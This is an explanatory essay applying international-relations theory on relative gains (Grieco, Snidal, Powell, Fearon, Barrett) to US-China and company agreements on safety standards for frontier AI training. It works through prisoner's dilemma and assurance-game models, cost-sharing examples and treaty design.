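# Relative-gains concerns in agreements on safety standards for frontier AI training

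## What relative gains are and what a shared training standard asks of its parties

In the study of international relations, a relative-gains concern is a party's worry that a rival will gain more from an agreement than it will itself. This worry can stop an agreement that would leave every party better off. Frontier training is the development of the most capable general AI models, including the reinforcement learning that follows the first training run. Relative-gains concerns are relevant here because the states and companies that do this training are competitors, and a safety rule that slows them all may also change who is ahead.

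The United States and China are the clearest example. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Even if an agreed cap on the computing power used for any one model made both countries safer, it would bind American companies first and limit them where they are furthest ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", has argued against slowing down in general because the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He was not discussing a treaty, but the same reasoning applies to one.

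Some in China worry about the opposite. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed the views of Chinese experts from the newspaper Global Times, who read the American debate about slowing down as a way to hold China back before it closes the gap. So the leader fears that a rule would shrink the gap and the follower fears that it would freeze it, though the same rule can't do both.

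### Absolute and relative gains

A party's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than a rival. If a safety rule is worth 3 to one country and 5 to another, both gain in absolute terms, but the first has a relative gain of −2.

Scholars disagree about how much that −2 should matter. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that insecure states must ask who will gain more, because a state that takes two thirds of a joint gain may use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), started from similar premises about self-interested states with no government above them, and tried to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow. As his critic Joseph Grieco reads him in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988),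 Keohane thought relative gains would impede cooperation only where states pursue "positional goods" such as status. Grieco replied that states can worry about relative gains without wanting to come out ahead. He called them "defensive positionalists", afraid that a gap in gains will strengthen a state that may later turn on them, and he represented that fear with a coefficient that varies from one relationship to another. The two camps may disagree less about frontier AI than they seem to. Charles Lipson, who sided with Keohane, expected states to be sensitive to relative gains in security relationships, and the AI competition between Washington and Beijing is at least partly a security relationship.

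### Two games

Two small games recur in this literature. In each, developers A and B choose whether to follow a safety standard or break it. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps | B breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the standard whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both break it and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both kept it.

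| Assurance game | B keeps | B breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by keeping the standard if B keeps it too. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will. Keeping the standard is then worth 4p to A, and breaking it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so A keeps it when p is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the standard is worth 3p and breaking it is worth 1 + 4p, so breaking it is better for A whatever the value of p.

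The table that fits depends on what a party believes about training without safeguards. A party that thinks a carelessly trained model endangers its owner as much as anyone else will prefer joint restraint to racing ahead alone, which makes the situation an assurance game. A party that expects the winner to take a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to settle who holds power afterwards, faces a prisoner's dilemma. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, describe a mixture in which the United States and China share an interest in human survival but diverge, somewhere between the best and worst outcomes, over "relative gains and the distribution of power".

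### What a standard could contain

A shared training standard is a safeguard on frontier training that several states or companies accept together. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out most of the candidate safeguards in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The second essay proposes American law, but the safeguards in it could equally go into an agreement between rivals. These safeguards would impose quite different kinds of burdens.

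- Developers could assess risks before each training run and before using a new model in-house, as well as before a release. Amodei would also make them report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The developer pays in staff time and disclosure, and rivals and the public get the warnings for nothing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, does not know how to specify such a report so that a company would find it hard to game. If nobody does, the conscientious developer pays most.
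- Containment means keeping a model in training away from outside systems and from thieves. Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Much of this benefit returns to the developer who pays for it. The public gains as well, while a follower who was profiting from leaks loses, so a leader can like containment for selfish reasons.
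- Outside evaluators could work inside each company with an employee's access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and treats them as the key to verifying any other commitment. Everyone who needs to trust the developer benefits. The developer risks exposing trade secrets, and the more it has, the more it risks; thezvi thinks companies have already stopped short of full access for this reason.
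- Limits on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind a model) cost most to whoever has most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times the compute of the step before, so a developer who gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. All parties get slower and safer progress, and the follower also gets part of the gap.
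- Each party could match the others' safety research. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, Mynavi News reports. Published findings are a public good, a benefit that reaches outsiders as well as those who paid for it. Hence the matching: a rival that contributes nothing can still read the papers, and its engineers have meanwhile stayed on capabilities.
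- Finally, the parties could agree to pause. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve its successor. Everyone shares the added safety. If all comply, each party loses the same number of weeks, though the one with the most revenue at stake presumably loses more money.

The effect of a delay on the gap between leader and follower depends on how much the follower relies on the leader's work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or reusing proven methods. If American companies keep building models and only delay their release, Chinese developers have less to copy and the gap may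 even widen. A compute ceiling has the opposite effect. Negotiators could combine the two measures to make an agreement more balanced, but the parties would then have to bargain over the combination.

### Three obstacles

A government that refuses to sign may have any of three reasons. It may fear that a rival will gain more even if everyone complies. It may expect the rival to cheat, for instance through a breakout, a secret advance while the others keep to the agreement. Or it may want an agreement but prefer different terms. People often confuse these reasons, but they need different remedies. Better monitoring, for example, does not help a government that fears the results of full compliance.

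In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon treated bargaining and enforcement as two successive stages. Almost any subject allows many possible treaties, so states must agree on one before they are tempted to break it. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and each holds out for it, even though the delay hurts it, until one gives way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If either catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

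A deal survives this second phase only if the following holds for each state:

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]

Here s is the state's yearly benefit under the deal, a is what it gets per year by cheating while the other complies, and c is what it loses per year when nobody cooperates. Its discount rate is r, and Δ is the time before the other side can detect a breach and respond. Suppose a = 2, c = 1 and r is a steep 1 per year. If the two states split a benefit of 1 evenly, the deal holds as long as each can detect and respond to a breach within about eight months. If one state gets only 0.2, that limit drops to about six months, because that state has more reason to cheat. An uneven split therefore weakens a deal even when neither state cares about the gap itself.

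Patience makes enforcement easier, and Fearon's more surprising result is that it makes bargaining harder. Let x and y be what the first state gets from its better and its worse deal. When neither side concedes at once, the expected wait for agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of not cooperating. As r falls towards zero the wait grows without limit. A state that expects to live under a treaty for decades has good reason to hold out for the right one. The result leans on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon concedes that once states can split the benefits any way they like, bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

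Fearon treats the fear that a partner will gain more as a problem of credible commitment, like the fear of cheating. It blocks a deal if two conditions hold: the states cannot bind themselves not to use a later advantage to extort more, and they cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Retaliation, the usual answer to cheating, may fail here because the party that has fallen behind may no longer be able to hurt the other. A decisive lead in AI would be an extreme case of this. Fearon is sceptical of the realists on the second condition because he thinks they never explained why states could not adjust the split.

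Fearon's standard of proof is correspondingly strict. To blame relative gains for a failed negotiation, one must show that leaders feared a specific disadvantage would lead to military danger or economic extortion. Hard bargaining over shares is not enough, so he finds the evidence in Grieco's trade cases slim. A lack of talk about cheating does not prove much either, because states that expect cheating seldom open serious talks. Fearon's reading of the early Cold War shows how evidence can distinguish fear of cheating from disagreement over terms. Some of the evidence suggests fear of cheating. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, American officials called arms control unenforceable, and serious bargaining began in the early 1960s with atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could detect for itself. Other evidence points to disagreement over terms. In June 1955,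 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was holding out for better terms, so better inspections would not have changed his position.

Negotiators over AI training could find out which obstacle they face by changing one part of an offer at a time. If they add reliable verification and keep the terms the same, a party that feared cheating should now sign. If they set a final deadline that everyone believes, a party that was holding out for better terms should accept a worse deal rather than none. A party that fears its rival will gain more will still reject both offers, and should return only if the terms preserve the present balance or the rival can bind itself to limits on how it uses its gains. Real governments probably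 have several of these concerns at once, which would make the results harder to interpret.

Nobody has run these tests, and the public statements so far express different concerns. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down is "absolutely correct". That worry is about a rival outside the rule, so a rule that verifiably bound both countries would go a long way to meet it. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, answered the American calls to slow down with "Development is paramount", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Taken at face value, this means he thinks broad restraint does more harm than good, which is not a relative-gains concern. If he is right, there may be no joint gain to divide. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*,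 Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be large enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be the larger the better. These were a few conversations on one trip, but if the people who decide think the same way, adjusting how the gains are split will not help, because they would not accept any split.

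## Formal models with two parties

A government that wants the largest lead it can get, whatever the terms, is the extreme case of a concern that comes in degrees. Grieco gave those degrees a scale in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* by writing a state's view of an agreement as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state itself gains from the agreement and W is what its partner gains. U is how much the state values the agreement once it has compared the two gains, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with k = 0 considers only its own gain. If k = 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's gain. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

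Rewriting the formula as U = (1 + k)V − kW makes the size of k easier to interpret. A state would give up as much as k/(1 + k) units of its own gain to deny its partner one unit. That is a quarter of a unit at k = 1/3 and half a unit at k = 1. As k grows, the amount approaches one unit. In that limit, any gain for one state is an equal loss for the other, so they have no reason to cooperate.

Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) finds two faults with the formula. First, it is less strict than Grieco's own prose. Grieco wrote that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. Suppose a state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. Then U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state signs even though its partner gains much more. Lieshout treats this as a flaw in the formula, but it seems fairer to fault the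 prose, which describes a state with an infinitely large k.

His second objection is that Grieco neglects the status quo. A state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance against a common enemy, and still join because the enemy would otherwise destroy it. The formula can account for this if V and W both measure the change from what would happen without an agreement, and if the state signs whenever U is above zero. The examples below use it that way. This baseline matters for AI because a government that refuses a training standard will face whatever gap the race produces, rather than today's gap.

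### How k changes a game

Take the assurance game from the previous section. (All the numbers in these examples are invented for illustration.) If both developers have the same k, the table becomes:

| Assurance game with k | B keeps | B breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps | 4, 4 | −3k, 3 + 3k |
| A breaks | 3 + 3k, −3k | 2, 2 |

When both parties keep the standard or both break it, their payoffs don't change, because there is no gap between them. Breaking the standard alone is now worth 3 + 3k to A, which exceeds the 4 it gets when both keep the standard if k is greater than 1/3. Above that threshold, A does better by breaking the standard whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the standard and A breaks it, A loses 1 and B loses 4, before the gap is counted. A therefore breaks the standard if it would give up more than a quarter of a unit of its own payoff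 to reduce B's by one, which is the case when k exceeds 1/3.

The agreement becomes difficult to sustain well before k reaches 1/3. The probability that B will keep the standard must now be above 2/3 + k, rather than above 2/3. At k = 0.2, A has to be about 87% sure that B will keep it, and few governments have that much confidence in a rival.

The switch to a prisoner's dilemma depends on Grieco's applying k to gaps in both directions, so that his state enjoys being ahead exactly as much as it dislikes being behind. That fits badly with his description of states as defensive. Suppose instead that A dislikes falling behind but gets nothing extra from being ahead. A then gets only 3 from breaking the standard alone and still gets 4 when both parties keep it, so no value of k creates a prisoner's dilemma. A higher k does mean that A must trust B more. The probability that B will keep the standard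 has to be above (2 + 3k)/(3 + 3k), which is three quarters at k = 1/3 and five sixths at k = 1. Good enough monitoring could therefore persuade a party that fears falling behind to keep the standard, but a party that wants to be ahead would still break it even with perfect information about its rival.

Any concern for relative gains (k > 0) makes cooperation harder in a game that is already a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the gain from cheating on a partner who complies rises from 5 − 3 = 2 to 2 + 5k. If the game is repeated and a single breach ends cooperation for good, cooperation lasts only if each party values the next round at least (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k) as much as the present one. This threshold is 50% at k = 0 and 78% at k = 1.

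In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) reached a general result about two actors that partly supports Grieco. Relative gains impede cooperation between them and give theorists a good reason to treat international anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But if the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, Snidal finds that the pursuit of relative gains matters much less, and it matters less still with more than two competitors. In the two-party assurance game, how much less depends on the margin by which the parties prefer joint restraint. If joint restraint were worth 6 to each developer instead of 4, k would have to exceed 1 before breaking the standard became attractive. Evidence that careless training endangers the developer itself would therefore make an assurance game more likely and make it harder for relative-gains concerns to disrupt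 cooperation in that game.

The same structure appears outside international relations. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) uses an assurance game (also called a stag hunt) between players who prefer relative gains to study how people's concern with their position affects joint production.

### A common benefit and unequal costs

These games treat the two developers as identical. In an actual safety standard the main source of relative gains is probably that one party pays more than the other. Suppose the standard gives both parties the same benefit B, say a lower risk of a catastrophe that would hit them equally, and costs them c_i and c_j. Party i gains B − c_i and party j gains B − c_j. The gap between them is

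(B − c_j) − (B − c_i) = c_i − c_j

so the common benefit drops out of the comparison. Party i accepts only if

B > c_i + k(c_i − c_j)

With B = 10, c_i = 6 and c_j = 2, party i gains 4 and party j gains 8. Party i accepts if 10 > 6 + 4k, or k < 1. If k is above 1, it rejects the deal even though it would gain 4, because party j would gain 8. Party j gains more than party i, so it accepts at any k.

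Shifting the costs changes this a great deal even when their sum remains 8:

| Cost to i | Cost to j | Party i refuses when k exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | never |

A greater common danger also makes agreement easier. If B rises from 10 to 14 and the costs stay at 6 and 2, party i refuses only when k is above 2. For any finite k, party i will agree if B is large enough, because raising B adds to the absolute gain and leaves the gap unchanged. This requires both parties to get the same benefit. If party i thought itself safer to begin with and got a benefit of only 8 while j still got 10, the difference in benefits would add to the gap, and i would refuse at any k above a third.

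Under this condition, when Washington and Beijing agree about a rule's benefits and costs, only one of them can have a relative-gains objection to it, because if c_i − c_j is positive, c_j − c_i is negative. If both object to the same rule on that ground, either they disagree about what it would do or one of them is using the objection to bargain. Technical study can at least partly address a disagreement about the rule's effects.

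Party j could also transfer some of its gain to party i. A transfer of 2 would leave each with a gain of 6, and both would sign at any k. A smaller transfer is enough for most values of k. At k = 2, for example, party i breaks even with a transfer of only 0.8. Snidal made this argument against the realists before Fearon did. According to Fearon, Grieco replied that real states can and sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect bargaining to routinely settle the matter. The first half of this reply is weak, since states that accept unequal gains are evidence against a high k. The second half is better, because someone has to negotiate the transfer, and it is not obvious that money or other concessions can compensate for a lead in AI.

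Fearon also mentions that the states may be risk-averse and unsure who will gain more, a possibility the literature had not developed. Such states might prefer no agreement to any possible division, even one that is fair on average.

A more radical objection comes from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post for students that takes up his argument, treats all gains as relative because states bargain over things they must divide, like two people splitting a dollar. For example, when China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border in 1993, India lost relative to what it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The post calls such later benefits a "dividend" and treats them separately from the division itself. This describes the fight over costs well, since party j must pay whatever party i saves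 if the total is fixed. It is less helpful for the decision to sign, because B, the reason to have a safety standard at all, is a dividend in this sense.

### Powell's model

None of this explains why one state should have a k of 0.1 and another a k of 2. Halás, in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, complains that the original debate never formalised the coefficient, and proposes a formula that accounts for the distribution of capabilities. Lieshout had already argued that states are less sensitive to gaps in payoffs when their capabilities differ a lot. If he is right, concerns about relative gains hinder agreement most when the two states are closely matched.

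Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, uses no coefficient for concern about relative gains. The states in his model care only about their own absolute gains, and he changes the constraints they face, in particular the cost of using force.

1. Two states can make an agreement that benefits both, but one will gain more.
2. The state that gains more will be stronger, relative to the other, in a later conflict.
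3. Nobody can hold it to a promise not to use that strength. If force is cheap enough, using it pays.
4. The other state foresees this and sets the later loss against the present gain. If the loss is larger, it refuses the agreement.
5. If force is expensive, the stronger state has no reason to use it. The gap is then harmless, and the weaker state accepts an unequal deal.

A cruder model than Powell's can show this in numbers. In the earlier example, the standard gives party i a gain of 4 and party j a gain of 8. The two then face a dispute over something worth 20, of which each holds half. Either can attack, and the winner takes all 20, but fighting reduces each party's payoff by F. Evenly matched parties each have a 50% chance of winning, and each unit of difference in gains adds five percentage points to the chance of the party that gained more.

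Without the standard, the parties are evenly matched. An attack is worth 10 − F, which is less than the 10 each already has, so neither attacks and each keeps its 10. With the standard, party j's advantage of 4 gives it a 70% chance of winning. An attack is now worth 14 − F to j, so it attacks if F is below 4.

If F is 5, party j does not attack, and party i signs and ends up with 4 + 10 = 14. If F is 3, party j attacks, and party i can expect 4 from the standard plus 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3 from the war, for a total of 7. Party i would have 10 without the standard, so it refuses to sign.

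An observer who knew only Grieco's formula would infer that party i had a k of zero in the first case. In the second, signing leaves i worse off by 3, so the observer would solve 4 − 4k = −3 and infer a k of 1.75. Party i's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the cost of fighting has fallen. In Powell's approach, k therefore results from the situation, and changing the situation can lower it.

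The two parties might prefer a settlement to a war. When F is 3, war is worth 11 to party j and 3 to party i, so both do better if i hands over an amount between 1 and 7. This is the extortion that Fearon had in mind. Party i refuses the standard only if it expects to hand over more than 4. The k that an observer would infer now ranges from 0.25 to 1.75, depending on how well each side bargains, which is one reason to distrust any single estimate of k for a pair of countries.

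A fairly small payment can save the deal. With F at 3, a payment of 0.5 from j to i cuts the gap from 4 to 3. An attack is then worth exactly 10 to j, no better than peace, so i can sign safely even though j still gains much more. Under Powell's logic, the gains can be unequal as long as the gap is too small to be worth exploiting.

The example also illustrates Fearon's point about risk. Suppose the standard is worth an average of 6 to each party, but one will get 9 and the other 3, and nobody knows in advance which. With F at 3, the party that comes out ahead will attack. Its expected payoff is then 22 and the other party's is 4, so signing gives each party an even chance of either, averaging 13, while refusing guarantees 10. A risk-neutral party would sign, but a government responsible for its country's survival might well refuse. Frontier AI could fit this case, because the parties would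 have to agree on a standard before they know which of them it will favour.

A decisive lead can be modeled by changing how much the gap affects the odds of winning instead. If each unit of the gap shifted the odds by 12.5 points, an advantage of 4 would make j certain to win, and j would gain by attacking for any F below 10. The concern therefore depends both on how readily a gain turns into power and on the losses from using that power. Open war between nuclear states is enormously destructive, which on Powell's account should keep k low. That would not reassure a government that expected advanced AI to disable its deterrent or to give its rival some form of coercion short of war.

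### The exchange of 1993

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it leaves out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the benefits of making different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

Powell had a good reason to take up the question at that level. Realists and their critics had been assuming different preferences, and evidence about behaviour cannot easily settle a dispute of that kind. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* contrasts this with economics, where economists assume that a firm maximises profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and use the market to explain why it behaves differently. The post adds that Powell returned to the point in 1994, arguing that scholars had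 mistaken concern with relative gains for a cause when it is an effect of the security environment, such as whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

How much Grieco's objection weakens the argument depends on the additional source of concern about relative gains. Economic leverage is easy to accommodate. If a state can use its larger gain to pressure its partner over trade or chips, the same reasoning applies, with the lower cost of coercion in place of the cost of war. Status is harder to accommodate. If a government would hate being second just as much when its rival was harmless, changing the cost of force would not remove its concern about relative position.

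A single refusal does not show whether a government fears an attack or cares about rank. In the example, party i rejects the standard if it fears an attack, and also if it has a built-in k of 1.75. A change that makes the gap harmless without altering the split of gains, such as a better defence or a binding limit on how the rival may use its gains, would distinguish the two motives. A government that fears an attack should then sign, while one that cares about rank should still refuse. This test would do little to refute Grieco's model, because he allowed k to vary from one relationship to another, but it would help negotiators decide what to work on.

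Grieco criticized Snidal more harshly, arguing that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. The new proof therefore has little bearing on a standard between Washington and Beijing alone, since Snidal had already granted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states.

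## Formal models with many parties

A state that falls behind its partner in an agreement can still pull ahead of all the states that stayed out, which is impossible when there are only two states. Snidal found that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, but he allowed one exception. Relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the most central, and frontier AI looks a lot like that case.

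### Why numbers dilute the concern

海老名 (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, presents Snidal's notation for two states, which subtracts r times the other state's payoff from a state's own payoff. The coefficient r is positive and represents fear of the other state's growing strength, or envy. Grieco's formula, (1 + k)V − kW, where V is the state's own payoff and W is the other state's, is the same on a different scale. Dividing it by 1 + k gives V − rW, with r = k/(1 + k), so k = 3 corresponds to r = 0.75.

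To cover many states, let state i compare its gain with a weighted average of everyone else's:

U = v_i − k × (weighted average of v_j − v_i)

The weights w, which add up to one, show how much of i's concern falls on each rival. The derivations in this section are illustrations that apply this formula to invented numbers, not Snidal's own proofs.

Suppose i can make a deal worth g to itself and h to one partner, and nobody else's position changes. The partner's gain enters the average only at its weight w, while i's own gain counts against every rival at once. The average gap is therefore wh − g, and i accepts if

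(1 + k)g > kwh

Take g = 2, h = 5 and k = 3. The third column below gives the left side minus the right side.

| States, equally weighted | Weight on the partner | Value of the deal to i | Value if i minds only being behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | −7 | −7 |
| 3 | 1/2 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 1/4 | +4.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 1/5 | +5 | +0.2 |

With three states, i gains 2 for itself. It loses 4.5 by falling 3 behind its partner and gets back 3 by moving 2 ahead of the outsider, with both gaps at half weight (1.5), for a total of 0.5. Part of the dilution therefore comes from the value i places on moving ahead of the state that stayed out. A defensive state of the kind Grieco described places no value on this. Dilution still occurs for such a state, but more slowly, so it accepts only once there are six states rather than three. The last column shows its values.

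With more competitors, it also takes a stronger concern for relative gains to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the previous section's two-party example, any k above 1/3 did so. If those two developers are among three equally weighted competitors, and the third's payoff doesn't depend on the game's outcome, the threshold rises to 1. With four competitors it is 3, and with five or more no k is high enough. But a game that is already a prisoner's dilemma stays one.

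A smaller r might also shorten negotiations. 海老名 simulated two governments that repeatedly appoint negotiators and renegotiate. When neither government cared about the other's gains, they got very close to an efficient deal in about seven rounds. When each subtracted 0.9 of the other's gain, they needed between 50 and 100 rounds to get as close, and at a coefficient of 1 the talks made no progress. Governments with high coefficients gained little from each further round, so real governments might well give up long before round 50. The simulation has only two governments, so applying it to an r diluted by the presence of more governments is an extrapolation.

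### When one rival carries most of the weight

The number of states appears nowhere in the condition (1 + k)g > kwh. It matters only if more states mean less weight on the partner. In the example, i rejects the deal whenever the partner's weight is above

(1 + k)g / (kh) = 8/15

or about 53%. A government that puts 60% of its weight on one rival and spreads the other 40% over 190 countries values the deal at −1. It would value it at −1 if there were only one other country, or a thousand. In any deal with that rival it acts as if the world had about 2.7 equally weighted states.

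The threshold also falls as k grows, towards g/h, which is 40% here. For a state that minds only being behind, it is already as low as 2/9, or 22%, at k = 3, so the deal can fail even if no single rival dominates that state's attention.

The same government would sign the same deal with a country that carried 10% of its weight, because the deal would then be worth +6.5 to it. In such a world, relative-gains concerns therefore push cooperation towards partners who matter little, rather than stopping it altogether, which fits Snidal's remark about the pattern of cooperation. This pattern is bad for AI safety because the states that matter least to each other as rivals are probably not the ones doing the most dangerous training.

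Grieco's objection to Snidal's assumptions in their debate seems strongest against the assumption that a state gives equal weight to every partner's gains. Realists don't think a great power worries as much about a small state such as Portugal as about its main rival. Under the formula used here, if a partner's weight stays above the threshold, adding more states can't make a deal with that partner acceptable.

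Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, challenged two other assumptions. The first is that states compare absolute amounts; Mosher thinks they compare percentage gains. The second concerns the origin of additional states, which in practice usually come from the breakup of old ones, as when the Soviet Union dissolved. With both assumptions changed, Mosher found that relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises. He also made predictions about mergers, such as the European Union.

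An example (not Mosher's) shows how the two changes can cancel the dilution. State i and its only rival each have a power of 100. A deal would add 2 to i's power and 5 to the rival's, or 2% and 5%, and at k = 3 state i values it at −7. The rival then breaks into two states of 50, i puts half its weight on each, and one of them takes the same deal. The gain of 5 is now 10% of that state's power, so i puts half the weight on twice the percentage and still values the deal at −7. If the smaller state gained only 2.5, its gain would be 5% again and the dilution would return in full. The cancellation therefore depends on whether a successor state can gain as much from a deal as the whole country could.

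Where new competitors come from matters for AI developers too. If Washington regards every Chinese AI company as part of one rival, a new laboratory in Hangzhou increases the number of competitors but does not reduce the weight Washington gives to China's gains.

### When outsiders benefit too

The deals considered so far benefit only their two signatories, but much of the benefit of a training standard would be a public good, since a lower risk of a cross-border catastrophe also helps countries that did nothing to prevent it. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Union's research database CORDIS, argues that Snidal modelled only two cooperators facing outsiders and that his conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states that care about both absolute and relative gains. The evidence is the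 researcher's own master's dissertation, and the summary gives no proof, but a short derivation supports the claim.

Let n states have equal weights. Of these, m join an agreement and pay c each, and all n get the benefit B. A member gains B − c and an outsider gains B. The member is level with the other m − 1 members, and each of the n − m outsiders is c ahead of it. Compared with no agreement at all, the agreement is acceptable to a member if

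B > c[1 + k(n − m)/(n − 1)]

With c = 4, k = 1 and three members, B must exceed 4 in a world of three states, 6 in a world of five and 7.6 in a world of 21. Adding states without adding members makes the agreement harder to accept, because each additional state gets the benefit without contributing.

A single state deciding whether to join faces a different comparison, because the others may go ahead without it. Say its participation would add d to everyone's benefit. Joining costs it c, and that cost sets it back against all the others at once: outsiders who were level with it are now c ahead, and members who were c behind are now level. However the other states divide between members and outsiders, the average gap worsens by exactly c. So the state joins only if

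d > c(1 + k)

The result here does not depend on n or m. Unequal weights would not change it either, because they still add up to one. With c = 4 and d = 5, a state that cares only about its own payoff contributes without any treaty. A state with k above 0.25 refuses, whether there are three states or 200.

Agreement is easier among defensive states, which worry about falling behind but don't mind losing their lead over other members. When such a state considers joining, its only concern about relative gains is the outsiders that would then be ahead of it. That concern shrinks as others join and disappears for the last state to join, leaving only the ordinary incentive to free-ride.

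Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, studied players who want superiority over each other, in what he called an N-person Game of Difference. The condition above roughly indicates how such players would treat a public good. If they care only about the difference between their own payoff and others', k is in effect infinite, and none of them will contribute for any finite benefit, however many players there are.

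Taylor also had a more general reason to doubt that large numbers help. Mancur Olson had argued that members of larger groups are less likely to provide a public good voluntarily. Taylor agreed with critics who had shown that this doesn't always hold, but he gave little weight to either side's argument because both relied on a static model, and most public-goods problems recur. When they do, people can cooperate on condition that others cooperate too. The size effect he took most seriously is that this becomes harder as the group grows. Large numbers can therefore reduce the concern for relative gains in a private deal while making it harder to track who is complying and respond to those who aren't. Taylor did think that many public-goods problems are better described as assurance games or games of chicken than as prisoner's dilemmas, and that some cooperation is then more likely. In a game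 of chicken, each player would prefer that others do the work but will do it if nobody else will.

### Clauses that delay entry into force

If a treaty binds nobody until certain states have joined, none of those states can free-ride by staying out, because the others would not be bound to contribute either. Each must therefore compare the whole agreement with no agreement.

Write q for the share of a member's weight that falls on states outside the agreement. (With equal weights, q is (n − m)/(n − 1).) The agreement is then acceptable if

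B > c(1 + kq)

If the treaty takes effect only once every state to which a government gives any weight has joined, q is zero, so the relative term disappears and the condition becomes B > c. This doesn't require every state to join. If a government puts 80% of its weight on one rival, requiring only that rival to join lowers q to 0.2.

Requiring every rival to sign before the treaty starts removes the relative term only if the members' costs are equal. Otherwise, the gap between their costs comes back, as it did with two parties. The requirement also gives bargaining power to the last rival to sign, which can demand concessions in return for signing.

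A more serious problem is that the states that have signed may not mean it. The economist Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out when such threats are credible. In the simplest version of his model, each of n identical states can contribute at a cost of c to itself and give d to every state, itself included. Because c is larger than d, no state contributes alone. He then asks when all n can sustain full cooperation by a self-enforcing treaty, meaning one that relies on no higher authority and that the members would not want to renegotiate after a breach. The answer is

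n ≤ 1 + c/d

Take c = 4 and d = 3, which allows only two states. The reason is easiest to see by supposing that five try.

1. All five contribute, and each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11.
2. One withdraws. The treaty tells the remaining four to stop contributing as well, which would leave everyone with nothing.
3. If the four carry on, they get 4 × 3 − 4 = 8 each. They would rather have 8 than nothing, so they carry on.
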